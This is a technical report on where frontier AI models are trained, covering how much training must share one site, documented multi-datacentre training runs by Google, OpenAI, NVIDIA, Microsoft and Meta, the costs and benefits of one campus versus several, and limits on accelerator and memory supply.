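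Companies could also define the categories differently. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose regular public reports on computing use that would count rollouts as "internal inference", alongside evaluations and the coding agents that staff use. Anthropic has begun to publish some figures. It estimated that in one week of July 2026, safety work took 6% of its research computing and AI-led research took 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These figures divide computing by purpose, so they don't show how much of the work needed closely connected chips.

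### How much has to be in one place

Developers can already split most of their computing, including serving users and running experiments, across sites, although each large experiment needs enough chips at a single site.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If half of them were used for research and training, and final training runs took 9.6% of that half, as in 2024, those runs would occupy an average of roughly 84,000 H100-equivalents over a year. Doing all of that work in one 100-day run would take about 305,000, or 18% of the total.

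If pretraining and reinforcement learning each take half of the run's chip time, and rollouts take 80% of the reinforcement learning, then 40% of the run is rollouts, which can be done at other sites. A single site doing the other 60% over 100 days would need about 183,000 H100-equivalents. That is 11% of OpenAI's total and about half the capacity of the largest site the company was using.

The result depends heavily on how much computing the developer puts into its largest run. If final runs took 30% of research computing, the same calculation would give 570,000 H100-equivalents, a third of the total and more than any site OpenAI was using. The developer would then have to split the pretraining too, make the run longer, or find a larger site.

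Anthropic's recent runs appear to have been small compared with its total capacity. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, cites company statements that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. The largest models may have used more. At 30% utilisation, the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 39 hours with 8-bit numbers, or 79 hours with 16-bit numbers.

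### How the division could change

Jaghouar and colleagues expect rollouts to take a growing share of computing as models attempt harder tasks. In their method, the model learns from differences in score between its 16 attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing if all 16 get the same score. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, 81% of tasks produce both successes and failures. At a success rate of 1%, only 15% do, so the developer has to generate nearly seven groups of attempts for each useful one. A larger share for rollouts would favour distributed sites, though Prime Intellect has an interest in that outcome because it builds software for pooling distant chips.

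Limits on AI development could also shift computing towards reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining loss alone would therefore leave developers free to put more computing into reinforcement learning, which is easier to spread across sites.

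A new training method could instead make close connections more important. If a model updated its parameters while still working on a task, and every copy needed each update promptly, the sites would have to exchange data far more often. Sending the full 2-trillion-parameter model every 5 seconds would take 3.2 terabits per second, half the traffic of pretraining it with data parallelism. Sending only the changes might reduce that, but by less if each update made larger changes.

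## Which developers have trained across sites, and how far apart?

Google trained two generations of its Gemini models across several datacentres, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters. Neither company has published the distances. NVIDIA has trained synchronously over about 1,000 km, but only in a speed test on 3,072 GPUs. Microsoft has built a network for joint training between sites about 1,100 km apart, but it did not name any model when it announced the network.

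The table grades the evidence for each case. In a *production run*, the developer released the model it had trained. In a *test*, engineers measured speed or quality. *Infrastructure* means a company has built or announced suitable equipment but has not named a model trained on it.

| Date | Developer | Model or system | Distance | Chips | Method | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Not published | Several pods of 4,096 TPUs | Synchronous data parallelism | Production run |
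| 2024 | Google | Iowa–Nebraska campuses | About 24–80 km | Not published | Synchronous | Infrastructure (analysts' account) |
| February 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | Not published | 100,000 GPUs at most | Not published | Production run on several clusters |
| 2025 | NVIDIA | Nemotron-4 340B | About 1,000 km | 3,072 GPUs | Synchronous data parallelism | Test |
| 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 | Not published; perhaps neighbouring buildings | Several pods of 8,960 TPUs | Synchronous data parallelism | Production run |
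| Late 2025 | Microsoft | Fairwater Wisconsin and Atlanta | About 1,100 km | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs | Dedicated network for joint jobs | Infrastructure |
| 2026 | Cursor | Composer 2 | United States to Europe | Not published | Reinforcement learning with distant rollouts | Production run (rollouts only) |
| April 2026 | Google | 12-billion-parameter model | Four US regions | Eight learners | Decoupled DiLoCo | Test |
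| April 2026 | Google | TPU 8t clusters | Not published | More than 1 million TPUs | Network between sites | Infrastructure |
| October 2026 | Meta | Muse Wonder, on Prometheus | Buildings on one campus | Part of a cluster of hundreds of thousands of GPUs | Not published | Production run at one site |

### Google's Gemini models

Google trained its earlier PaLM 2 model in a single facility, but it trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023, across several datacentres. *Gemini* (Google's Gemini Team, 2023) describes groups of 4,096 TPU v4 chips called SuperPods. Each SuperPod split the model among its own chips, and the SuperPods used data parallelism with one another, so mainly gradients travelled between datacentres. The team found Google's network fast enough to synchronise the SuperPods at every training step. The paper doesn't give the number of SuperPods or the distance between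 datacentres.

Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that the run used multiple sites and multiple clusters within those sites, but he wouldn't say how many. He said it was spread out because space and power limited the size of a cluster in one place, and because a run on several sites could survive a power problem at one of them. The second reason suggests that the sites had separate power supplies, which would make this a true multi-site run, though the sites could still have been only a few kilometres apart.

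Google kept several copies of the model's current state in the chips' memory, so that when a machine failed, the run could recover from an intact copy instead of loading a checkpoint from storage. Goodput on Google's largest training job rose from 85% to 97%, even though Gemini used far more chips than PaLM 2.

Google's Gemini Team (2025) reports in *Gemini 2.5* that it trained the model using synchronous data parallelism over multiple pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips in multiple datacentres. The run therefore used at least two pods, or 17,920 chips. Epoch AI suspects that the datacentres were neighbouring buildings, and nothing in the team's description contradicts this.

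The failure rate is only weak evidence of how many chips were used. The team reports hardware interruptions several times an hour. If that means two interruptions an hour on two pods, each chip would fail about once a year, the rate Google later assumed in its Decoupled DiLoCo simulations. At Meta's latest rate of one interruption per 54,000 GPU-hours, two interruptions an hour would imply 108,000 chips.

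The run lost little time to these interruptions. When some chips failed, the software removed their group and training continued at about 97% of full speed. The delay was tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more for a conventional restart. Over the whole run, the chips were calculating 93.4% of the time, and about 4.5% of the steps were repeats made while engineers investigated problems with the model. That leaves about 89% of the time for new steps. Synchronous training across several datacentres can therefore be efficient in production, at least over whatever distance Google used.

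### Google's linked campuses

The best public clue to the distance between sites comes from outside analysts. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) describes two regions where Google has several large campuses close together.

In the first region, the campuses in Council Bluffs, Iowa, and in Omaha and Papillion, Nebraska, are about 15 miles (24 km) apart, and a fourth, in Lincoln, is about 50 miles (80 km) away. The analysts estimated that Council Bluffs and Papillion together exceeded 500 MW in 2023, and forecast that all four campuses would form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. The second region, around Columbus, Ohio, has three campuses, which they expected to total 1 GW by the end of 2025.

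Distances like these hardly affect synchronous training. Light takes about 0.4 ms to travel 80 km through fibre, while a large training step can take several seconds. Bandwidth matters more. Patel and colleagues assume that Google could reach about 5 Pbps between campuses in one region and 1 Pbps between regions. At those rates, sending a model's 100 trillion parameters at 4 bytes each (3.2 petabits) would take 0.64 seconds within a region and 3.2 seconds between regions.

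Patel and colleagues also report that Google already had software, called MegaScaler, that divided synchronous runs among campuses in the same region, but they don't say which models Google trained that way. They report TPU v4, v5 and v6 chips at New Albany, near Columbus, so Google could have trained either Gemini generation partly in Ohio, but this doesn't establish where the training took place.

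They suggest that Google could eventually connect the two regions, around Omaha and Columbus, for a single training run of several gigawatts. The cities are about 1,100 km apart, so this would be much more ambitious than joining campuses around either one.

Google's statements in 2026 mostly describe what its equipment can do. In *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric*, Siman-Tov and Singh (2026) write that training now needs more power and space than a single datacentre has. Google's new network, Virgo, connects up to 134,000 of the company's TPU 8t chips and carries only traffic between accelerators. An older network, Jupiter, joins several sites for very large runs and also carries data to and from storage.

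Google Cloud advertises that it can combine more than a million of these chips at several sites into one training cluster. At 134,000 chips per Virgo network, that would take at least eight networks. The claim doesn't include the speed of a training run on that many chips.

Google publishes less about training now than it did in 2023. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* names TPUs as the hardware and explains in general terms that pods of them can handle large models. That description fits a run at one site or at several.

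### OpenAI's GPT-4.5

OpenAI wanted to use about ten times as much computing power for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4. Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect, said in a company video that no single cluster had enough computing power available, so OpenAI had to adopt "multicluster training". *GPT 4.5*, a web page of notes on the model, reproduces this part of the transcript.

The statement is direct evidence from the developer about a model it released, but two clusters can be in neighbouring buildings on the same site, and Tootoonchian gave no locations, distances or training method. Choukse and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, mention training jobs that fill several datacentres on the same grid. They don't name a model, and one grid can cover many US states.

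The GPT-4.5 run was also small enough to fit at a single site. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. GPT-4.5 therefore used at most 100,000. At 30% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, 100,000 H100s would have taken about 82 days to do the 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates the run used. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100s by September 2024, five months before OpenAI released GPT-4.5. OpenAI split the run because it didn't have a large enough cluster of its own in time, although powering one was possible.

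Keeping the run going was difficult. Tootoonchian said the run was at the edge of what OpenAI's systems could handle, and that another tenfold increase would require better fault tolerance. A participant in the same video expected 10 million GPUs to work together on one AI system someday, though they might not all communicate with one another.

### OpenAI's return to a single site

OpenAI trained at least two later flagship models each at a single site. It trained GPT-5.5 at the Abilene campus, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Texas site is presumably also Abilene, which had enough chips in early 2026. OpenAI may still have generated rollouts or synthetic data elsewhere.

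The largest known training run in 2026 used a single site, because that site had grown faster than OpenAI's training runs. Analysts had expected training to spread across several sites. In 2024, Patel and colleagues described a plan by OpenAI and Microsoft to connect very large campuses and spread giant training runs across the United States.

OpenAI also made it easier to connect so many GPUs in one place. Its *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), a network protocol that OpenAI developed with Microsoft, NVIDIA and other companies. MRC spreads each transfer over hundreds of routes and avoids a failed route within microseconds.

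The network behind it treats each 800-gigabit connection as eight 100-gigabit ones, so a switch with 64 ports at 800 gigabits has 512 at 100 gigabits. In each of the eight parallel networks, a lower switch can use 256 ports for GPUs and 256 for connections to upper switches. With 512 lower switches, each network can connect 512 × 256 = 131,072 GPUs through only two layers of switches.

OpenAI uses the MRC protocol in Abilene and at Microsoft's Fairwater sites, and has trained several models with it. Sites that use the same protocol can run separate jobs, so this isn't evidence that a single training run spanned Abilene and Fairwater.

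The next large run could also fit at one site. PC Gamer reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has mentioned plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online. At 2.7 kW each, 400,000 GB200s would need about 1.1 GW. Epoch AI's estimates for Abilene, about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, work out to almost exactly 400,000 chips, though OpenAI may not use all of them for one model.

### NVIDIA's test over 1,000 km

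Of the cases here, NVIDIA's test most clearly measures how much synchronous training slows over a long distance. NVIDIA first trained Nemotron-4 340B, a language model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs in an Oracle datacentre in Chicago. It then repeated the measurement with half the GPUs in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia.

| | Chicago only | Chicago and Ashburn |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 3,072 | 1,536 + 1,536 |
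| Distance | None | About 1,000 km |
| Round-trip delay between sites | None | 21 ms |
| Utilisation | 51% | 49% |
| Speed relative to one site | 100% | Over 96% |

NVIDIA also lists 375 servers of eight GPUs, which would make 3,000 rather than 3,072. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

The training software worked with a measured round-trip delay of 21 ms, about twice the 10 ms expected over a direct 1,000 km fibre route. The difference suggests that the actual route was much longer than the straight line, or that equipment along the way added delay.

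As in the data-parallel designs described earlier, each datacentre added up its own gradients before sending anything to the other. Each GPU then held the local total for one slice of the model, so the datacentres only had to exchange totals for matching slices. NVIDIA's software sent these in chunks while the GPUs did other work. Each datacentre kept a full copy of the optimiser state, so that didn't have to cross the link.

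NVIDIA lost less than 4% on real equipment over 1,000 km, whereas in the simulation by Papavasileiou and colleagues, H100s took 26 times as long to train over that distance as over 0.3 km. NVIDIA's test used fewer GPUs than the largest simulated case, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The result supports attributing most of the simulated slowdown to the simulation's many small messages, more than to the distance itself.

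NVIDIA published only the speed of its two-site setup. It didn't report the number of training tokens, the prediction error or a finished model, so there is no evidence that it completed a full run this way. The missing results matter less for judging model quality than they would for DiLoCo. Synchronous data parallelism does the same arithmetic wherever the chips are, so splitting the work between cities shouldn't make the model worse. However, a short test is weak evidence that the link and both sites would stay reliable for months.

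NVIDIA didn't publish the batch size or the capacity of the link. If the GPUs were H100s using 16-bit numbers, they processed about 730,000 tokens per second at 49% utilisation, so a batch of 9 million tokens would take roughly 12 seconds.

| GPUs | Time per step | Bandwidth to send the gradient within one step | Round-trip delay as a share of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 12 s | 0.4 Tbps | 0.2% |
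| 100,000 | 0.4 s | 14 Tbps | 6% |

The second row is for 100,000 GPUs, assuming the same model, batch size and utilisation. Frontier runs would probably use larger batches, which make each step longer, and larger models, which need more bandwidth. NVIDIA suggests that its technology could eventually connect more than 500,000 GPUs across several datacentres, about 160 times as many as it tested.

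### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Microsoft has made the most explicit claim about joint training over a long distance. Its Fairwater site in Atlanta began operating in October 2025, and dedicated fibre connects it to the first Fairwater site, about 700 miles away in Wisconsin. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, general manager Alistair Speirs described the result as "a network of sites supporting that one job".

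Microsoft gives power and land as the reasons for building its Fairwater sites so far apart. Its *Infinite scale* explains that large training jobs are outgrowing what one facility can hold. Each site can connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs in a single network, and the link between sites is meant to let developers use more than that.

Microsoft's cross-site training was still mainly a plan for future models when the company made the announcement. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud business, said developers would need to train across regions but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". Microsoft didn't name a model, a start date or the number of GPUs that had worked together across both sites.

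"One job" could also mean several things, because Microsoft lists pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, evaluation and synthetic data generation as parts of modern training. For example, Atlanta could generate rollouts for a model that trains in Wisconsin, and both sites would be working on the same model without exchanging gradients. But Microsoft also describes GPUs that share their results and update the model at the same time, so it clearly wants the network to support synchronous training too.

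Distance would not rule that out. Light takes about 5.6 ms to travel 700 miles of fibre, which is close to the distance in NVIDIA's test. The capacity between the two sites is harder to judge. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said in 2025 that the company's AI network supported up to 400 Tbps. If one pair of sites could use all of that, sending a 16-bit gradient for a 2-trillion-parameter model would take 0.08 seconds. Microsoft says the Fairwater network should support models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. At 100 trillion parameters, sending the gradient would take 4 seconds, about as long as a whole step in Epoch AI's 10 GW design.

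Microsoft's figure of 120,000 miles of fibre covers a network across the United States, and the company doesn't say how much of it runs between Wisconsin and Atlanta. The figure may also be much larger than the length of the cable routes, because telecom companies often count every strand in a cable separately. Counted that way, a 700-mile cable with 170 strands would contain about 120,000 fibre miles.

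Developers also had little need to join the sites at first. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates for Epoch AI that Atlanta alone could do 23 such runs per month in December 2025. At that rate, about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP per month, training GPT-6 Astra would take about two months. Microsoft's own MAI-Base-1 model needed far less than a whole site. Microsoft trained it on 8,192 GB200 GPUs in one place, according to the model's technical report.

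### Meta's Prometheus

Meta's Prometheus cluster spans several buildings in New Albany, Ohio, so it counts as one site under the definitions used here. Two years before Meta described the cluster in October 2026, New Albany was an ordinary datacentre campus that handled web traffic. Meta has since connected its traditional buildings to new ones designed for AI and to lighter structures that it can put up quickly. Together they contain hundreds of thousands of GPUs, which Lee and colleagues describe as working like a single machine.

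Because its buildings vary, Meta installs many of its GB200 systems as two racks of 36 GPUs instead of one rack of 72. The two racks still share the fast links that tensor and expert parallelism need.

Meta used the first phase of Prometheus to train Muse Wonder, a model it has released. That makes Prometheus stronger evidence for large multi-building systems than a network with no known training run. But "hundreds of thousands" describes the whole cluster, and Muse Wonder may have used only part of it. The reliability figures Meta published for the run are consistent with a wide range of sizes.

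Meta plans to use a million GPUs for Prometheus. If they were all GB200s, they would need about 2.7 GW, more than twice the facility power of Abilene today. If Meta had to put some of them on another campus to get enough electricity, Prometheus would become a multi-site system. Meta is already building the kind of high-capacity links between regions that such a system would need.

### Anthropic and SpaceXAI

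Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that Anthropic, like Google and OpenAI, was already carrying out plans to train across several campuses. Anthropic now has access to large amounts of computing at Amazon's New Carlisle site and at both Colossus sites. Those sites use different kinds of chips, which would make a synchronous run across them harder unless each site received a suitable share of the batch. Anthropic could also use the sites separately, for work such as experiments, rollouts and serving.

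SpaceXAI's published plans point to a single site, Colossus 2, for its next large model, Grok 5.

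## If training can be split, why do developers keep building larger campuses?

NVIDIA lost less than 4% of its training speed when it split training between sites 1,000 km apart, and Google has trained released models across several datacentres. Yet OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on one campus, and SpaceXAI and Meta keep enlarging theirs. A developer that can get enough power at one site has good reasons to train there, but splitting may save years for a developer that can't.

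### What one campus makes easier

Epoch AI lists checkpointing, scheduling and synchronisation among the tasks that become harder when sites are far apart. No developer has published how reliably a months-long training run works over a distance like NVIDIA's 1,000 km.

Every long-distance link can also break. How much training time is lost depends on whether the run can continue without the missing site. Suppose each of three equal sites is cut off for 22 hours a year, at different times. A run that needs all three loses 66 hours, or 0.75% of the year. If the other two can keep training, the run loses a third of its capacity for those 66 hours. That is equivalent to losing 22 full hours, the same as a single campus that is cut off for 22 hours a year. Link failures are therefore a weak reason to avoid splitting, provided the software can drop a site and add it back later.

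A single campus needs approval from fewer authorities than several sites do. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* suggests that one 5 GW datacentre might cost less than five 1 GW ones, partly for this reason, but doesn't estimate the saving. Fibre that crosses state lines needs further permits. Building at more sites also means more communities may object, and 71% of US adults oppose building AI datacentres in their area, according to a March 2026 Gallup poll cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*.

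Very large campuses can lose part of this advantage. xAI's Colossus 2 campus depends on regulators in both Tennessee and Mississippi because its gas turbines are across the state line. Epoch AI suggests xAI may have put them there to get approval faster.

The last argument for a single campus is that future training methods may require one. Any method that works across distant sites also works on one campus, but the reverse isn't true. If developers adopted a method in which all the chips exchanged data constantly, the owner of scattered sites couldn't use them together. So far, though, reinforcement learning and synthetic data have made training easier to split. A 1 GW site holds about 367,000 GB200 chips, so the owner of three such sites could still use the new method on a third of its chips at a time. The risk is much greater for a developer with dozens of tiny sites.

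### What several sites make easier

Power is the main reason to split. Mark Zuckerberg said on a podcast that Meta would probably build bigger clusters "if we could get the energy to do it" (reported by Epoch AI). Grid queues and transmission lines limit what one location can get, and utilities prefer customers they could replace. Property developers on a panel covered by Bisnow said that sites of 100 MW or less remain far easier to power than gigawatt campuses. Many of these smaller sites are former factories that already have a grid connection. The panellists have an interest in selling such sites, but OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly seeking datacentres of 20–30 MW while their gigawatt projects lag (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*). Santos (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI pursue smaller AI data center deals*, links their search to growing demand for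 inference, so it shows that small sites are quicker to get, but not that anyone plans to pretrain a frontier model on them.

A developer with several sites can also keep adding more, as Google has done around Omaha. Epoch AI estimates that Google's four neighbouring campuses there each had 80,000 to 160,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2026. Together they had about 510,000, as many as OpenAI's Abilene campus at the time, so Google can get the capacity of a giant campus without needing all the power in one place. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes a ranking that counts Google's campuses around Omaha as one site and those around Columbus as another, and puts the two groups in the top two places.

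Having several sites also protects a developer from trouble at any one of them. In May 2026 the NAACP asked for an emergency injunction that could have stopped one of the world's largest AI sites by shutting down the turbines in Mississippi. xAI replied that its datacentres "cannot currently function" without them, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects.

This protection has a limit. Suppose each project has an 80% chance of opening on time, independently of the others. A developer with one 3 GW project has a 20% chance of having no capacity on the planned date. With three 1 GW projects, that chance falls to 0.8%, but the chance of having all 3 GW on time also falls, from 80% to 51%. Some problems, such as a shortage of transformers, would delay all three projects.

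### Forty small datacentres instead of one campus

In *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers*, Ben Lorica (2026), who writes the newsletter *Gradient Flow*, considers a more extreme split, asking whether forty 25 MW sites could replace a 1 GW campus by using spare capacity on the existing grid. Opposition to large campuses is growing, and the incoming governor of Texas, where OpenAI has its Abilene site, has promised to pause approvals of new datacentres.

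According to Lorica, small sites may spread the problems of a large one across more communities instead of solving them. They may still need backup generators, air permits and noise controls, and a small site can overload a local grid. In one simulation of San Francisco, two AI sites totalling 11 MW exceeded a transformer's capacity. In another simulation, a 25 MW site near Houston had spare power at night but almost none on summer afternoons.

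Small sites don't always escape the rules for large ones. Lorica cites an analysis of 55 utility pricing plans, half of which set the threshold for a large customer at 25 MW or less. A new PJM rule groups related facilities within a mile of one another once their combined demand reaches 50 MW. Forty widely separated sites would avoid that rule, but each would need its own grid connection.

A 25 MW site holds about 9,200 GB200s, plenty for serving users or generating rollouts, but experiments disagree on how well separate sites can pretrain a model together. The company Core Automation trained a model with about 32 billion parameters across sites in the United States and Asia, joined by a 25 Gbps connection, and reported slightly better results than its baseline. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues, 2026) describes a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained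 on three supercomputers up to 7,400 km apart, using a method similar to DiLoCo. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained in one place.

That error is about 6% higher on the logarithmic scale that training runs normally use. Charles and colleagues found an increase of only 0.7% with four copies of a model of similar size. Palanciyan and colleagues combined NVIDIA and AMD chips and allowed sites to join and leave, so the difficult setup may explain more of their result than distance does. They call their method "operational rather than competitive".

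Neither experiment involved anywhere near forty sites. By Epoch AI's rough rule for DiLoCo, forty separate copies would need about twice the compute of one, so splitting a gigawatt this way would waste about half of it. Synchronous training would avoid the loss of quality, but all forty sites would need fast dedicated links.

### When developers will have to join sites

In October 2025, Epoch AI predicted that companies would get as much power as they could at each site and link distant sites only when they had to. For clusters above 10 GW, it expected them to prefer linked sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

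Events since then fit the first part of the prediction, but the second part is untested because nobody is close to 10 GW. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028, or roughly 2.7 to 3.2 GW of facility power. Crusoe says a campus it is building in Wyoming could eventually grow to 10 GW, which would raise the threshold. Companies are nevertheless preparing to link sites long before they reach the threshold. Microsoft has already connected its Fairwater campuses, and Meta plans to spread AI work across regions hundreds of kilometres apart, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*.

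In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast more precisely that developers probably wouldn't need to split training for two years. Epoch AI started from Grok 4, which xAI trained on about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and assumed growth of 5 times per year. The table compares that trend with the largest site.

| Date | Largest run on Epoch AI's trend (H100-equivalents) | Largest single site (H100-equivalents) |
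|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 100,000 | 370,000 |
| November 2026 | 500,000 | 1,475,000 |
| November 2027 | 2,500,000 | 2,000,000, rising to 3,500,000 (projected) |

The forecast held in its first year. The largest site had three times the capacity the trend required, and GPT-6 Astra probably needed about half of what the trend allowed.

The margin looks smaller in the second year. Epoch AI expected the largest run to need 2.5 million H100-equivalents and Fairwater to have twice that. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power, the completed Fairwater campus in Wisconsin would have about 2.7 million. Vera Rubin chips could more than double that, but Microsoft isn't due to finish the site until 2028. The jump to 3.5 million in the table is Epoch AI's projection for a different campus, in Cedar Rapids, Iowa.

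Such projections can be badly wrong. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Meta's Prometheus had 760,000 H100-equivalents and expected it to reach a million by October. It later cut its estimate of current capacity to 536,000 and now projects 1.16 million in the third quarter of 2028.

The largest site in the world may also belong to a competitor. In the June projections, OpenAI's largest listed site in early 2028 is in the United Arab Emirates, with 2.0 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic's largest, apart from its share of Colossus 2, is New Carlisle, with 1.7 million. If either company's training runs caught up with Epoch AI's trend, that company would have to split a run across sites by the end of 2027. If runs keep growing as slowly as the known ones have, both companies could keep each run on a single campus for longer.

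### One 3 GW site or three 1 GW sites

Suppose a developer wants 3 GW of facility power in two years. One location can supply all of it, but only in year four, while three others can each supply 1 GW in year two. The two-year timing is realistic, since Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build gigawatt-scale datacentres in two years or less. But Epoch AI counts from when land clearing becomes visible, so the developer would need to have found the land and arranged the power before the two years began.

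Three gigawatts can run 1.1 million GB200s. Having them two years earlier provides 2.2 million chip-years, before any loss from splitting. Given NVIDIA's result, synchronous training over good links could plausibly lose 5%. A pessimistic estimate is a loss of about 20%, since three DiLoCo copies would need about 1.24 times the compute by Epoch AI's rough rule. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) found in simulations that splitting barely changes the compute needed, unless there are many sites with little memory and bandwidth. It also notes that the loss at frontier scale is unknown.

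The comparison also depends on whether the single campus opens all at once or in stages. The second column below is for a campus that has 1 GW in year two, 2 GW in year three and 3 GW in year four.

| Useful chip-years by year four | Campus opens all at once | Campus opens in stages |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 0 | 1.1 million |
| Three sites, 5% loss | 2.1 million | 2.1 million |
| Three sites, 20% loss | 1.8 million | 1.8 million |
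| Gain from splitting | 1.8–2.1 million | 0.7–1.0 million |

Splitting 3 GW of capacity across three sites instead of one would add only about 7% to the cost. At Colossus 2's prices, the datacentres and chips would cost about $90 billion. About $27 billion of that would be for buildings, using the construction cost in Epoch AI's 10 GW design. If three sites cost 20% more to build than one, a deliberately high guess, they would add $5.4 billion. A 2,000 km fibre ring with 6 Pbps links would add at most $0.9 billion at the corrected prices given earlier.

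Splitting mainly provides chip-years sooner. If the chips last five years in either case, three sites provide no more chip-years than a single campus, and each useful chip-year costs 13% more with a 5% loss, or 34% more with a 20% loss. A developer who waits for the single campus can also buy better chips. If energy efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, chips bought in year four will do about twice as much work with the same power. A campus that opened all at once with those chips would overtake the three sites' total output within two years, unless the owner of the three sites also replaced its chips.

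Those two years could still be decisive for a company whose competitors release new models every few months. Splitting causes this loss only while the sites work on the same pretraining run, not when they serve users or generate rollouts.

Delay is a bigger threat to the plan than lost efficiency. Even if splitting wasted half their computing, the three sites would still be level in year four with a campus that opens in stages. But a nine-month delay at all three would erase their lead if splitting also wasted 20% of their computing, as would an eleven-month delay with a 5% loss. If only one site opened a year late, the developer would still be well ahead.

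## How many accelerators can the chip industry supply?

Linking sites gets around the limit on power at any one location, but it doesn't increase the supply of chips. By October 2025, NVIDIA had shipped about 3 million chips outside China from its Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, according to a company disclosure cited by Epoch AI. A year later, judging by its revenue, NVIDIA was selling roughly 2 million accelerators per quarter, and buyers still wanted more than the industry could make.

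### From wafer to rack

An accelerator starts in a chip factory, or fab, which prints the processor's circuits onto silicon wafers. Each wafer yields dozens of rectangular dies. Memory makers stack memory dies to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging plant joins the processor and memory into one unit, and server companies build these units into racks. A shortage at any stage limits the supply of accelerators.

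TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the processors for nearly all the leading accelerators. A Blackwell chip contains two dies of about 800 mm² each, close to the largest area that a chip-printing machine can expose at once. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 60 of these dies. If 50 work, one wafer supplies 25 accelerators, and 2 million accelerators require 80,000 wafers.

TSMC sells wafers by process generation, and newer generations such as "3 nm" have denser circuits. Blackwell uses the 5 nm family and Vera Rubin uses 3 nm. The table compares TSMC's results for the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. The figures come from a Chinese transcript of its October 2026 investor call, reproduced in 张's *台积电法说会*. The dollar amounts for each process are approximate.

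| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $33.1 billion | $46.7 billion |
| 2 nm | Not yet in volume production | 8%, or $3.7 billion |
| 3 nm | 23%, or $7.6 billion | 33%, or $15.4 billion |
| 5 nm | 37%, or $12.2 billion | 28%, or $13.1 billion |

Revenue from 3 nm chips doubled in a year. That revenue includes phone chips and reflects any price increases, so the number of AI wafers may have grown at a different rate.

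New fabs take a long time to add supply. TSMC had built its second Arizona fab by October 2026, but was still installing equipment and expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027. A new 3 nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan, should start production in the first half of 2027. TSMC has decided to add another there, due in the first half of 2028, and a 3 nm fab in Japan is also due in 2028. The company is building or equipping about 20 fabs at once, compared with its usual four or five, according to 张 in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*.

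In the meantime, TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm wafers and trying to get more wafers out of its existing fabs. Converting equipment is faster than building a new fab, but it takes capacity away from older chips. Tesla and SpaceX have started their own chipmaking project, Terafab. TSMC is discussing a partnership but insists on operating any shared fab itself.

Three companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK hynix has more than half the market, and Samsung and Micron have roughly a quarter each, according to TrendForce estimates reported by Notebookcheck. Accelerators need more HBM with each generation. A GB300 chip has 288 GB, 3.6 times as much as an H100, but only about 2.5 times the peak arithmetic performance. Two million GB300s contain more HBM than all 4 million H100s and H200s that NVIDIA had sold outside China by October 2025.

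SK hynix has had no spare HBM to sell since 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix*. In late 2025, HBM, a type of DRAM, made up only about 20% of the company's DRAM shipments. Memory makers can therefore shift production from ordinary DRAM to HBM faster than they can build new fabs, but this causes shortages of ordinary DRAM. The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025) reports that customers had already reserved nearly all of SK hynix's 2026 output of every kind of memory.

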